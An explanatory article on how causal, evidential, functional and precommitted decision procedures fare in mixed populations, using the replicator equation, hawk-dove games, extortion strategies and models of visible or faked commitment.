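# How causal, evidential and precommitted agents fare in mixed populations

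## What does it mean for a decision procedure's success to depend on who else is present?

A decision theory is a rule for choosing what an agent does, given what it believes and wants. Philosophers mostly compare such rules on single problems, such as one agent facing a predictor or a copy of itself. Another way to compare them is to put agents with different rules into one population, let them meet in pairs, and see which kind earns the most over many meetings. The mathematics for this comes from evolutionary game theory, which biologists developed to study animals and which economists and philosophers have since used to study norms and bargaining.

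The oldest example of this dependence is the sex ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) recounts that R. A. Fisher asked in 1930 why many species have about as many males as females even when most males never mate. He answered that a male can expect more grandchildren than a female when females outnumber males, and fewer when males outnumber females, so the ratio settles at equality. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness: a type's payoff, read as its growth rate, changes with the shares of the types in the population. The success of a decision procedure can depend on the population in the same way. An agent that never backs down does well among agents that do, but badly among others like itself.

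### One encounter at a bridge

The game of chicken shows the effect on the smallest scale. Two drivers reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can insist or yield. Each does best by insisting while the other yields, and both do worst if both insist. The worked examples from here on use these payoffs, with the row driver's payoff first:

| | Other insists | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
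| **Insist** | −2, −2 | 4, 0 |
| **Yield** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

Biologists call the game hawk-dove. Two animals contest a resource of value V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury that reduces its payoff by C. Setting V = 4 and C = 8 gives the table above. Chicken is also a stock example in discussions of bargaining. The forum post *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* uses it for situations where the parties disagree about which of several efficient outcomes to aim for, and may race to commit to the one they prefer.

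What a driver should do depends on what she expects the other driver to do. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) frame the dispute between the rival theories as one over how her own choice should bear on that expectation.

A **causal agent** picks the act with the best expected effects. Its choice can't change the other driver's disposition, so it assigns the same probability q to the other driver insisting, whichever act it is evaluating. Insisting is worth −2q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 6q, and yielding is worth 2 − 2q, so it insists when q is below one half. If it sees that the other has committed to insisting, q is 1 and it yields, because yielding gets 0 and insisting gets −2. If it sees that the other is certain to yield, it insists and gets 4.

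An **evidential agent** picks the act with the best expected outcome given that it chooses that act, so it treats its own choice as evidence about similar agents. It needs two probabilities that the other driver will insist, one given that it insists itself and one given that it yields. Suppose it expects the other driver to match its act with probability m, whether it insists or yields. Insisting is then worth 4 − 6m and yielding is worth 2m, so it yields if m is greater than one half. Against an exact copy, m is 1, so insisting is worth −2 and yielding is worth 2. Against a driver it knows to be committed, its choice gives no evidence about what that driver will do, and it yields just as a causal agent would.

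The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes an act's efficacy in bringing about good results from its auspiciousness, or the good news it gives the agent. An act can be auspicious without doing any good. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) gives the example of an imaginary gene that causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. The gene is carried by 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and cancer strikes 80% of carriers and 20% of everyone else. If cancer is worth −100 and the pleasure of smoking +5, an evidential agent values smoking at −60 and abstaining at −26, so it abstains. A causal agent smokes, because abstaining cannot change its genes.

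Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, proposed a rule meant to keep the gains of both causal and evidential agents. Under **functional decision theory** (FDT), an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. An FDT agent yields to its copy, because the copy runs the same procedure. It smokes, because a gene neither runs the procedure nor predicts it. At the bridge, it insists against a driver who predicts it accurately and responds in the most profitable way, because the other driver yields if its procedure outputs "insist", giving it 4, and insists if the output is "yield", giving it 0. An evidential agent that has not yet observed the other's move also insists, because it treats its choice as evidence of the prediction. A causal agent treats the prediction as already made and bases its choice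 on q.

A **committed agent** binds itself before the encounter to a fixed act or demand, whatever the opponent does, so it calculates nothing at the bridge. In chicken, the commitment is normally to insist. Causal agents can have good reason to become committed ones, so the two types differ partly in when they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if she expects the agent to leave behind a visible $1,000. A causal agent standing in front of the boxes takes both. If the same agent is offered a binding promise to leave the $1,000 before the prediction is made, it accepts at once, because the promise can still affect the prediction. A driver who expects observant causal opponents has the same motive to remove her own steering wheel before she reaches the bridge.

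Defenders of causal decision theory grant that other agents sometimes earn more. They reply that some problems reward irrational acts, and that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance even though acting on it later is irrational. A population model does not settle this dispute, because it measures earnings, and someone who denies that earnings are the test of a rational choice can accept all of its results.

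### From payoffs to shares

Take the simplest population first, one of unconditional insisters and unconditional yielders who meet at random. Let h be the share of insisters. The fitness of a type is its average payoff over these random meetings. An insister meets another insister with probability h and a yielder otherwise, so insisters average 4 − 6h and yielders 2 − 2h. (These are the sums the causal agent did at the bridge, with h in place of q. A causal agent that knew the shares but could not tell whom it was facing would choose by them.)

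The replicator equation turns payoffs into change. A type's share grows in proportion to its payoff minus the population average:

dh/dt = h × (insisters' payoff − average payoff)

The average payoff is 2 − 4h², so the equation simplifies to dh/dt = h(1 − h)(2 − 4h). When insisters are 10% of the population, they earn 3.4 and yielders earn 1.8, so insisters spread. At 90%, insisters earn −1.4 and yielders earn 0.2, so the insisters' share shrinks. Both types earn 1 at h = 1/2, and the population returns to that point from either side. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) gives the resting point for hawk-dove games in general as V/C, which is 4/8 here.

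A population of only yielders earns an average payoff of 2. Once a few insisters arrive, the average gradually falls to 1. Under the replicator equation, strategies that earn more than the population average spread, even when their spread lowers that average.

The negative payoffs are not a problem, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the dynamics gives every agent a base fitness before it plays. The base is the same for every type, so it doesn't affect how they compare. When growth comes in generations, it affects only the speed of change. With a base of 10, a population with 10% insisters has about 11.2% in the next generation.

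John Maynard Smith and George Price approached stability from another side, by asking whether a strategy can resist a newcomer. Write π(x | y) for what strategy x earns against strategy y. A strategy s is an **evolutionarily stable strategy** if, for every other strategy m, one of these holds:

- π(s | s) > π(m | s), so that the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
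- π(s | s) = π(m | s) and π(s | m) > π(m | m), so that the newcomer does equally well against residents but worse than they do once it meets its own kind.

Always insisting fails in chicken because a lone yielder among insisters earns 0, while the insisters earn −2 against each other. Always yielding also fails, since a lone insister earns 4 and the yielders earn only 2. Insisting at random half the time passes. Every strategy earns exactly 1 against it, so the result depends on the second condition. Against a newcomer that insists with probability p, the half-time insister earns 3 − 4p, while the newcomer earns 2 − 4p² against itself. The difference is (1 − 2p)², which is positive unless p is one half.

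A weaker property, **neutral stability**, requires only that no rare newcomer does better than the residents. Newcomers that do equally well may still spread by chance. This matters for decision theories because two procedures that lead to the same acts in every encounter they actually have will get the same payoffs, so selection will not favor either one.

A population where half the agents always insist looks the same from outside as one where every agent insists half the time, since in both a driver meets insistence half the time. Karev (2018), in *Evolutionary games*, modelled populations that start with every possible probability of insisting. In the prisoner's dilemma and other standard two-act games, one pure act eventually displaces everything else. In hawk-dove, the overall frequency of insisting settles, but agents with many different probabilities survive, an outcome he calls "selection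 of everybody".

### Where a population can end up

With two types, the long run depends on one quantity, the first type's payoff minus the second's. If pairing is random, the graph of this difference against the first type's share of the population is a straight line. The first type's share grows where the line is above zero and shrinks where it is below.

If the whole line lies above the axis, the first type takes over from any starting share, and if the whole line lies below it, the second type does. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors take over from cooperators in this way. With Topper's payoffs (7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 and 1 when only one defects), a defector earns 3 more than a cooperator whichever type it meets, so the line is flat at a height of 3.

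In chicken, the insisters' advantage falls linearly from 2 when they are very rare to −2 when they are nearly everyone. It is zero when they make up half the population. This is a **stable polymorphism**, a lasting mix of types to which the population returns after a small disturbance.

A line that slopes up through the axis gives the opposite result. Suppose two drivers who meet each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. If a share x of drivers keep right, keeping right has an advantage of 2x − 1, which is negative when x is below one half and positive when it is above. Whichever convention starts with more than half the drivers takes over the whole population, and any small change to an even mix tips it toward one convention. Because of this **bistability**, a procedure that would do very well in a population of its own kind may never spread if it starts below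 the threshold.

Karev distinguishes all these cases by the gap between the types' payoffs at each end of the line. Only the signs of these gaps matter, so quite different games can have the same long-run behaviour.

None of these cases contains a cycle, and none can with only two types, because the state of the population is a single number. To return to a share it had left, the population would have to pass through some intermediate share in both directions, but the equation allows only one direction at each point. With three types, the state is a point in a triangle and can circle, as when rock loses to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. The argument about two types assumes random meetings and continuous change. Martin Nowak and Robert May placed cooperators and defectors on a grid and let them play only their neighbours. For some payoffs, the two types alternated indefinitely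 or kept invading each other's territory without settling.

### What growth stands for

The replicator equation applies to more than births and deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that imitation can produce it. Each agent compares its last payoff with that of a randomly chosen other and, if the other did better, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. This kind of imitation can destroy the advantage that prompted it. An agent that copies the insisters because they earn 3.4 helps create a population in which insisting earns 1. Jansson notes that individual learning can also approximate the equation when many agents interact and each repeats what has worked for it, though he warns that "fitness" has no settled meaning for ideas and habits.

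Designers who copy successful agents and retire unsuccessful ones would be a further case, and Topper's simulation comes close to modelling it. He suggests starting with 10,000 agents and running 100 rounds of random pairings, then copying 1% of the agents and removing 1%, with high earners more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed. A further 0.1% change type at random. These random changes can introduce types that are absent from the population, which the replicator equation cannot do. Under that equation, a population of pure yielders stays that way until somebody introduces an insister. Training may also select among procedures inside a single system. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that a language model came to favour causal decision theory after reinforcement learning on games in which it could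 give up one point to give its copy two.

Whatever drives the growth, a decision procedure affects such a model only through the acts it produces. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's condition for a fair comparison, that a problem may reward acts or predictions of acts but should not reward agents for their decision procedure as such. It also limits what a result can show, because a modelled strategy may not act as any decision theory would. Topper represents causal agents as plain defectors, which is accurate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where a causal agent defects against everyone. In Chicken, an unconditional insister fairly represents a committed agent, but an unconditional yielder matches none of the decision theories, because a causal agent that recognises a yielder insists. The even split between insisters and yielders is therefore a result about those two strategies, and it can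 change if the agents who yield do so only when they have to.

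## How do committed agents fare among causal agents who yield to them?

In this version of the bridge example, causal agents replace the unconditional yielders, and every driver can see whether the driver opposite has committed to insisting. Causal agents then yield to committed ones, and two committed agents always clash.

When two causal agents meet, neither can predict the other's act from its type. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) lists three equilibria for chicken, meaning pairs of strategies where neither driver gains by changing strategy alone. In two of them, one driver insists and the other yields. In the third, the evolutionarily stable one, each driver insists half the time and gets an average payoff of 1. The model starts from the third because nothing yet distinguishes the two drivers.

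The payoffs to the agent named in each row are therefore:

| | Meets a committed agent | Meets a causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed** | −2 | 4 |
| **Causal** | 0 | 1 |

### Where the mix settles

Let x be the share of committed agents, and let agents meet at random. Committed agents average −2x + 4(1 − x), which simplifies to 4 − 6x. Causal agents get 0 from committed agents and 1 from each other, so they average 1 − x.

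The first committed agents to arrive earn almost 4 while everyone else earns 1, so they spread. Their advantage is 3 − 5x, where x is their share of the population, and it reaches zero at x = 0.6. At a share of 50%, committed agents earn 1 and causal agents earn 0.5, so the committed share grows. At 70%, committed agents earn −0.2 and causal agents earn 0.3, so it shrinks. The committed share therefore returns to 60% from either side, which makes this mix a stable polymorphism.

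At 60%, both types earn 0.4. In the all-causal population, everyone earned 1.

The average payoff is 1 + 2x − 5x², where x is the committed share of the population. It rises to 1.2 when a fifth of the population is committed, returns to 1 at two fifths, and then keeps falling. The first committed agents raise the average because a committed agent and a causal one never clash. Together they get 4, while two causal agents get an average total of 2. But the committed agents take all of this gain, and causal agents do worse as soon as any committed agents appear.

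Here too, selection carries the population past the mix with the highest average payoff, which has 20% committed agents. At that share, committed agents earn 2.8 and causal agents 0.8, so the committed share keeps growing. Each additional committed agent lowers the payoff of everyone it meets, but its own payoff doesn't reflect that harm. Once the shares settle, 40% of meetings end in a clash, compared with 25% among causal agents alone.

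No agent can raise its average payoff by changing its own behaviour. A causal agent that refuses to yield to a committed opponent gets −2 instead of 0, and one that becomes committed still averages 0.4. Defenders of causal decision theory can point out that each causal agent is making its best available reply, and that committed agents do better than causal ones only while they are scarce and lose that advantage once the population shares settle.

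### What changes the share of committed agents

Write T for insisting against a yielder, S for yielding to an insister, P for a clash, and m for the average payoff when two causal agents meet. The resting point is

x* = (T − m) / ((T − m) + (S − P))

This is Karev's general expression for two types, with this model's payoffs substituted. An agent gains T − m by being committed when everyone else is causal, and S − P by being causal when everyone else is committed. At the bridge these gains are 3 and 2, which gives 3/5.

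Committed agents cannot enter if T is no greater than m, but in chicken T is always greater. Two causal agents do best on average either by both yielding or by one yielding to the other, and both averages are below T. So however well causal agents treat one another, a few committed agents can always do better, provided that committing does not itself reduce their payoff and that the causal agents can see it.

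Charging 3 or more to remove the steering wheel keeps committed agents out, because committing is then never worth the price. A price of 1 lowers their share to 40% and raises everyone's earnings from 0.4 to 0.6, even if nobody receives the money. Committed agents pay the price, but they clash less often because there are fewer of them.

At the other extreme, committed agents take over if a clash is as good as yielding (S − P = 0), because they then do as well as causal agents against committed opponents and better against causal ones. If a clash were better than yielding, causal agents would stop yielding. Both types would then insist against everyone and earn the same, so selection would favour neither.

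Between these extremes, the population's average payoff is higher when clashes are worse. The next table varies only the payoff for a clash, with m recalculated for each value because causal agents insist less often against each other when clashes are worse.

| Payoff for a clash | Two causal agents earn (m) | Committed share | Everyone earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | 77% | 0.15 |
| −2 | 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
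| −6 | 1.5 | 29% | 1.06 |

These shares also depend on agents meeting at random. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (Cassese, 2018) gives a version of the replicator equation for agents who each play a fixed number of neighbours. In one variant, an agent dies at random and its neighbours compete to fill the gap, so offspring end up next to agents of their own type. With the original bridge payoffs, the equation for this variant gives a committed share of 38% if each agent has four neighbours and 20% if each has three. The equation is an approximation for very large networks where an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other and payoffs have only a small effect on reproduction.

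### A convention among causal agents

A causal theorist's best reply is that the model makes causal agents needlessly bad at dealing with each other. They clash in a quarter of their meetings because they choose at random, which causal decision theory does not require.

Suppose all causal agents expect the driver from the north to go first. The driver from the south then does best by yielding, and the driver from the north does best by insisting, so both follow the convention for causal reasons. The driver from the north gets 4 and the driver from the south gets 0. An agent that comes from each side equally often averages 2.

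In one such convention, which biologists call the bourgeois strategy, the animal holding a territory fights for it and the intruder gives way. *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks* cites it as a well-known stable strategy in which one player plays hawk and the other plays dove.

People also seem to use roles when they have them. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played a hawk-dove game continuously for periods of 120 seconds. When the experimenters matched everyone within a single population, play came close to the mixed equilibrium. When they split the same players into two populations and matched each player only with members of the other population, play moved clearly toward an equilibrium in which one population insists and the other yields. So there is some evidence for both values of m, and 1 is the better guess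 when the players have no roles to go by.

Setting m to 2 lowers the committed share to 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, and everyone then earns 1, up from 0.4. But a population of only causal agents with the convention would earn 2, so committed agents still halve its earnings. They also lower the average as soon as they arrive, because there are no longer any clashes between causal agents for them to prevent.

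No other convention can do better. Two drivers at the bridge never get more than 4 between them, so causal agents can average at most 2 each among themselves. The convention doesn't affect the rest of the loss, which comes from yielding to committed agents. A committed driver from the south insists despite the convention, and the causal driver from the north gives way.

The average of 2 also assumes that agents trade places. A causal agent that always comes from the south earns 0 from everyone. It would gain by becoming committed if fewer than two thirds of the drivers it meets are committed. The experimenters described the equilibrium their two populations moved toward as "very inequitable".

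### Yielding makes commitment pay

Biologists have modelled a similar process, but starting with animals that don't adjust to their opponents and then introducing some that do. The University of Groningen's *2010 personalities* describes simulations of the hawk-dove game in which rare mutations could produce responsive individuals only after 30,000 generations. The responsive individuals spread, and hawks then became more common among the unresponsive ones.

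The presence of responsive individuals also favored consistency. In Karev's model, where no agent observes its opponent, many different probabilities of insisting survived. In the Groningen simulations, unresponsive individuals that always did the same thing eventually outdid those that varied. A responsive opponent will yield to an animal that reliably insists, but it has much less reason to yield to one that insists only half the time.

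Other traits can show the same feedback. *Recent models for adaptive personality differences*, a review, describes a model in which individuals can give up some of their payoff to find out how trustworthy their partners are. This is worthwhile only if partners differ enough. Once some individuals do it, selection pushes the population to split into trustworthy and untrustworthy types.

Johnstone's *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (2001) extended the hawk-dove game to include animals that watch contests between others and adjust their behaviour to what they see. Johnstone found that selection favours some eavesdropping if losing an escalated fight is harmful enough. None of these animals follows a decision theory, but an eavesdropper that backs down from a known hawk acts as a causal agent would.

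Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, came closer to comparing ways of deciding. His "dumb" players always use one fixed strategy. His "smart" players choose best replies and are divided into levels. First-level players know how many dumb players there are and what they play, and players at each higher level can also predict the levels below. Stahl asked whether evolution would favour the smarter players, a result that would have supported game theory's usual assumption that players are extremely intelligent.

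In Stahl's model, the smart players never drove out the dumb ones for good, as long as there was a highest level of smartness. If overall play settled down, every level survived and none had an advantage. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". His smart players know the mix of the population but not whom they are facing, so a player who always insists can't make a particular opponent yield. Committed agents at the bridge can, which gives them a further advantage.

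### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An agent can commit to a rule for responding to the other player instead of to a single act. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such rules for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using an extortionate strategy considers only the last round and cooperates with probabilities chosen to keep their own gains at a fixed multiple of their partner's, whatever the partner does. Both players' gains are measured relative to what they would get if both always defected.

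Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, studied a version of the game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. In most of their examples c is 1 and b is 3, so each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. One strategy that extorts twice its partner's gains cooperates with probability 5/7 if the partner cooperated in the last round, and defects if the partner defected.

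A partner that always cooperates with this extortioner averages 1.14 per round, and the extortioner averages 2.29. If the partner cooperates less often, both earn less. So an agent that takes the extortioner's rule as given and considers the effects of its own actions will cooperate every time, much as a causal agent yields at the bridge. When two extortioners meet, both average 0.

These payoffs are ordered as in chicken. If extortioners meet only unconditional cooperators and each other, T is 2.29, m is 2, S is 1.14 and P is 0, and the formula gives an extortioner share of 20%. This agrees with Hilbe and colleagues, who found that extortioners and cooperators coexist in the ratio c(χ − 1) to b + c, where χ is the multiple the extortioner demands. Everyone earns 1.83, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated. If extortioners demand five times their partners' gains instead, they make up half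 the population and everyone earns 1.25.

This result is about strategies, since the cooperators would cooperate with anyone. It is also fragile, because other strategies can invade the mix. In the population that is 20% extortioners, an unconditional defector would earn 2.4, more than either resident type earns.

Hilbe and colleagues therefore added three other strategies. One always defects. Another, tit-for-tat, copies the partner's last move. The third, win-stay-lose-shift, cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Agents tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally switched at random. Extortioners were never the most common type, but they helped cooperation to start. In a population of defectors, extortioners earn exactly as much as defectors do, so they can spread by chance. Win-stay-lose-shift can then take over if the population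 is large enough.

The researchers also ran simulations that drew ten million strategies at random from all those with a one-round memory. Extortion did better than chance only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a group that small, an agent can get ahead by keeping the others' earnings low, even if its own are poor.

Extortion did much better between two separate populations, where extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts, all starting as unconditional cooperators. When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, the hosts came to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. The slow hosts were in effect committed. Hosts that could adapt quickly would have switched to plain defection as soon as their symbionts cooperated, and cooperation would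 have collapsed.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) uses algebra to reach a similar conclusion about single populations. Its payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. An extortioner that demands three times its partner's gains over mutual defection earns 3.73 against a partner who makes the best reply, and the partner earns 1.91. Two extortioners earn 1 each. A newcomer that makes the best reply therefore earns more among extortioners than they earn from each other, and this holds for any finite multiple the extortioners demand.

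Their simulations tested related strategies that fix the opponent's score instead of extorting a share. One of these holds every opponent to 2. It earns 2.45 against win-stay-lose-shift, so it wins every match between them, but win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 from each other. T is therefore below m, which never happens in chicken. Under the replicator equation, the score-fixing strategy dies out from any starting share, and the results for populations of 1,024 agents, averaged over 40 runs, closely followed that equation.

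Szolnoki and Perc (2014) later found conditions in which extortion lasts longer. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, they had the same five strategies compete among neighbours on a network. When players copied more successful neighbours, extortion always died out. When players used myopic updating, switching to whichever strategy would score higher against their current neighbours, all five strategies could coexist. This required either a large temptation to defect or a network in which some players had many more neighbours than others. Myopic updating is closer to causal reasoning than imitation is, since the player takes its neighbours' strategies as given.

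Partners can also refuse to yield. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) presents a class of strategies that suppress extortion and steer spatial populations toward cooperation. But *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that partners have trouble disciplining an extortioner that gets a bonus for being more competitive. Such a bonus makes relative earnings matter, as they do in very small populations.

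People give in to extortion under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes lab experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the sessions were long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs earned more than generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given. One possible explanation is that people see no point in punishing a program to change its behavior. But the programs played only against people, so the results don't include the losses extortioners suffer when they meet each other.

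## How much depends on commitments being seen?

Committed agents did well at the bridge because every causal agent could see that they had committed. A driver who removes her steering wheel when the other driver isn't looking runs the same risk of a crash as one who is seen doing it, but gains less.

### Commitments that opponents sometimes miss

Suppose a causal agent recognises a committed opponent with probability a. It yields if it recognises the commitment; otherwise, it takes the opponent for another causal agent and insists half the time. The committed agent gets 4 when it is recognised and an average of 1 when it isn't, so its expected payoff is 1 + 3a. The causal agent gets 0 when it recognises the commitment and an average of −1 when it doesn't, because it then either yields for 0 or clashes for −2.

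| | Meets a committed agent | Meets a causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Committed** | −2 | 1 + 3a |
| **Causal** | a − 1 | 1 |

If x is the share of committed agents, their advantage over causal agents is 3a − (1 + 4a)x. The committed share therefore settles at

x* = 3a / (1 + 4a)

Committed agents can hold none of the population when causal agents recognise no commitments (a = 0), 21% when they recognise one in ten, 50% when they recognise half, and 60% when they recognise all of them (a = 1). Most of the increase comes before recognition reaches one half. Recognition also helps the causal agents, who avoid a possible clash each time they spot a commitment.

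At the resting point everyone earns 1 − (2 − a)x*. This payoff is lowest, at 0.25, when causal agents recognise half of the commitments. At that rate there are many committed agents, and causal agents still fail to recognise half of those they meet.

Fixing causal agents' rate of insisting at one half is a simplification that is a little unfair to them. A causal agent that knows some commitments are hidden can infer that an opponent with no visible commitment is more likely than not to insist, so it does better to yield. Causal agents will therefore insist less often, until opponents with no visible commitment insist half the time overall. The stable committed share is then 3/(8 − 3a) for any a above zero.

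| Chance of recognition | Committed share, fixed habit | Everyone earns | Committed share, causal agents adjust | Everyone earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | anything up to 50% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 0.59 | 39% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 46% | 0.77 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 |

Allowing for hidden commitments raises the committed share when a is below one third and lowers it slightly when a is between one third and 1. Both types gain from the extra caution because it leads to fewer clashes. Committed agents gain more than causal agents when most commitments are hidden, and less when most are visible.

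When nobody can see commitments (a is 0), cautious causal agents respond to committed ones by insisting less, and every mix with up to half the population committed gives everyone the same payoff. Committed agents can enter by random drift, but selection does not favour them. On either assumption, the first committed agent earns 3a more than the causal agents around it, so commitment has no advantage at the bridge when it can't be seen.

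### Refusing a bad offer

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use commitment to explain why people seem to act against their own interests. Most theories of how cooperation evolved rely on repeated dealings or on helpers tending to meet their relatives, but they argue that commitment is a separate route that needs neither. Being committed to an unselfish or vengeful act can raise an agent's fitness even when the act itself lowers it, because other agents treat a committed agent differently.

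One example is an ultimatum game over 4 euros. A proposer offers the responder some whole number of euros and keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who is offered 1 euro is choosing between 1 and 0, so she accepts. The proposer can foresee this and offers at most 1 euro.

Now suppose the responder has committed to rejecting anything below 2 and the proposer knows it. Offering 1 would leave him with nothing and offering 2 would leave him with 2, so he offers 2 and she never has to carry out her threat. The proposer reasons as a causal agent does. An uncommitted responder does too, and she ends up with less than a committed one because she takes the offer as given.

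In the ultimatum game, the committed player gains at the other's expense. Commitment can also benefit both players, as in a trust game that Akdeniz and van Veelen describe. The first player can keep 3 euros or give them to the second player, in which case they double to 6. If the second player has visibly committed to returning 4, the first gains by handing the money over, ending up with 4 euros instead of 3. The second ends up with 2 instead of 0.

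Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, showed that selection in the ultimatum game wipes out all tough responders unless proposers directly observe their commitment to rejecting low offers. A tough responder whom nobody recognises gets the same offers as everyone else and turns some of them down. Poulsen also found that toughness survives in a two-stage game where both sides make demands, and that it can waste almost all of the surplus.

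Akdeniz and van Veelen say that proposers don't need to recognise commitment every time, as long as it sometimes brings a better offer. How often they need to recognise it depends on how much a committed responder loses by refusing an offer when unrecognised. Suppose proposers offer 2 to responders they recognise as committed and 1 to everyone else. If they recognise commitment with probability a, a committed responder averages 2a, because it refuses offers of 1, and an uncommitted one gets 1. Commitment is therefore better only if proposers recognise it more than half the time. If the lower offer could be as little as one cent (0.01), recognition in slightly more than one meeting in 200 would be enough. At the bridge, the first committed agents gain from any chance of being recognised, because insisting against an unaware causal agent is worth as much to them as yielding.

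The opposite extreme is also unstable. If proposers always recognise commitment and only want to maximise their own payoff, they offer exactly the minimum the responder insists on. Selection then favours responders who demand more and more.

People reject low offers in laboratory experiments, even when they play only once. One common explanation is that they dislike unequal outcomes. Akdeniz and van Veelen object that responders reject fewer low offers when a computer generates them or when the proposer's only alternative was an even more unequal split. A fixed dislike of inequality would lead to the same rejections in all these cases. A disposition that evolved to influence proposers should depend on what the proposer could have done instead, as rejections did in the experiments. This is good evidence against the inequality explanation but weaker evidence that commitment is beneficial, because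 it doesn't show that tough responders earn more.

An experiment by Fehr and Fischbacher, which Akdeniz and van Veelen discuss, comes closer. Responders held out for more when proposers could see which offers their responder had accepted or rejected before. Some responders were probably building a reputation for toughness, which a causal agent would also do. But responders rejected some positive offers even when proposers had no such record, so some may have been committed. In another experiment, people who saw only photographs of the responders did better than chance at guessing who had rejected an unfair offer. So a is probably above zero for human faces, though perhaps not by much.

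### Looking committed without being committed

Akdeniz and van Veelen concede that it would be better still to look committed without being committed. At the bridge, a causal agent could visibly throw away a steering wheel but keep a spare under the seat. This faker insists against ordinary causal agents, who take it for a committed driver and yield, so it gets 4. It yields to anyone who looks committed, so it gets 0 against a committed agent and 2 against another faker, since both yield.

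In the fully visible mix of 60% committed and 40% causal agents, everyone earns 0.4, but the first faker earns 1.6. Fakers never do worse than ordinary causal agents against any opponent and usually do better, so the ordinary causal agents die out. The population ends up half committed and half fakers, the same split that unconditional insisters and yielders reach. Every driver now throws away a steering wheel, so an opponent learns nothing from seeing it. Everyone earns 1, which is more than when commitments were reliably visible, because opponents clash less often.

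That population settles down only because drivers cannot check for a spare wheel. Where agents can improve their detection, Akdeniz and van Veelen expect "a never-ending tug of war" between proposers, committed responders and fakers. Neither a population of genuinely committed responders nor one with no commitment is an equilibrium. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) describes the same two-way dependence among people who pretend to belong to a social group. The amount of pretence depends on how hard others try to detect it, and vice versa.

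### Paying to look

Some signs of commitment are hard to fake. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), Frank gives the example of blushing. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing at the time, but a known blusher has a great advantage when trust is required. In Frank's model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help them bind themselves to actions they will later want to avoid.

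But a blush helps only if someone is watching for it. *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a teaching page from Living Economics, starts from the fact that honest and dishonest people coexist. If cheats could only cheat each other, the better deals that honest people make among themselves would have driven the cheats out. So some cheats must get past honest people. This would happen if checking takes effort, because checking is hardly worth it when nearly everyone is honest.

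The outcome at the bridge also changes if looking reduces an agent's payoff. Suppose a causal agent can give up 0.1 per meeting to recognise every commitment, and that causal agents who don't look insist half the time against everyone. Looking saves an average of 1 when the opponent is committed and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if more than 10% of the population is committed. Committed agents do better than non-lookers only if there is more than one looker for every three committed agents.

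Committed agents and lookers therefore need each other. If the population starts with 5% committed agents and 1% lookers, both die out and the remaining agents earn 1 each. If it starts with 20% committed agents and 10% lookers, both spread until everyone else is gone, and the population settles at 62% committed agents and 38% lookers, all earning 0.28. This bistability did not arise when looking was free. Once the mix is established, the payoff deduction for looking slightly raises the committed share, because it applies only to the causal agents.

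In *Preferences and Cooperation*, Harris (2018) found a similar obstacle for a different trait. In his model, two types play a prisoner's dilemma. Materialists care only about their own payoff. Reciprocators also value mutual cooperation for its own sake and are willing to cooperate with someone they expect to do the same. Both can give up some fitness to improve their chance of learning the opponent's type. When this information is reliable and requires no such sacrifice, reciprocators spread because they can cooperate with each other and not with materialists.

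Requiring players to give up fitness for the information can prevent this, even if the amount is very small. If mutual cooperation adds only modestly to fitness, or if reciprocators value it very highly, they cannot spread from a small starting share because they give up too much fitness for the information. The amount a reciprocator will give up depends on how much it values cooperation, which is more than cooperation adds to its fitness. In these cases, reciprocators can even do better when they would have to give up more fitness for the information, because they then go without it while they are still rare.

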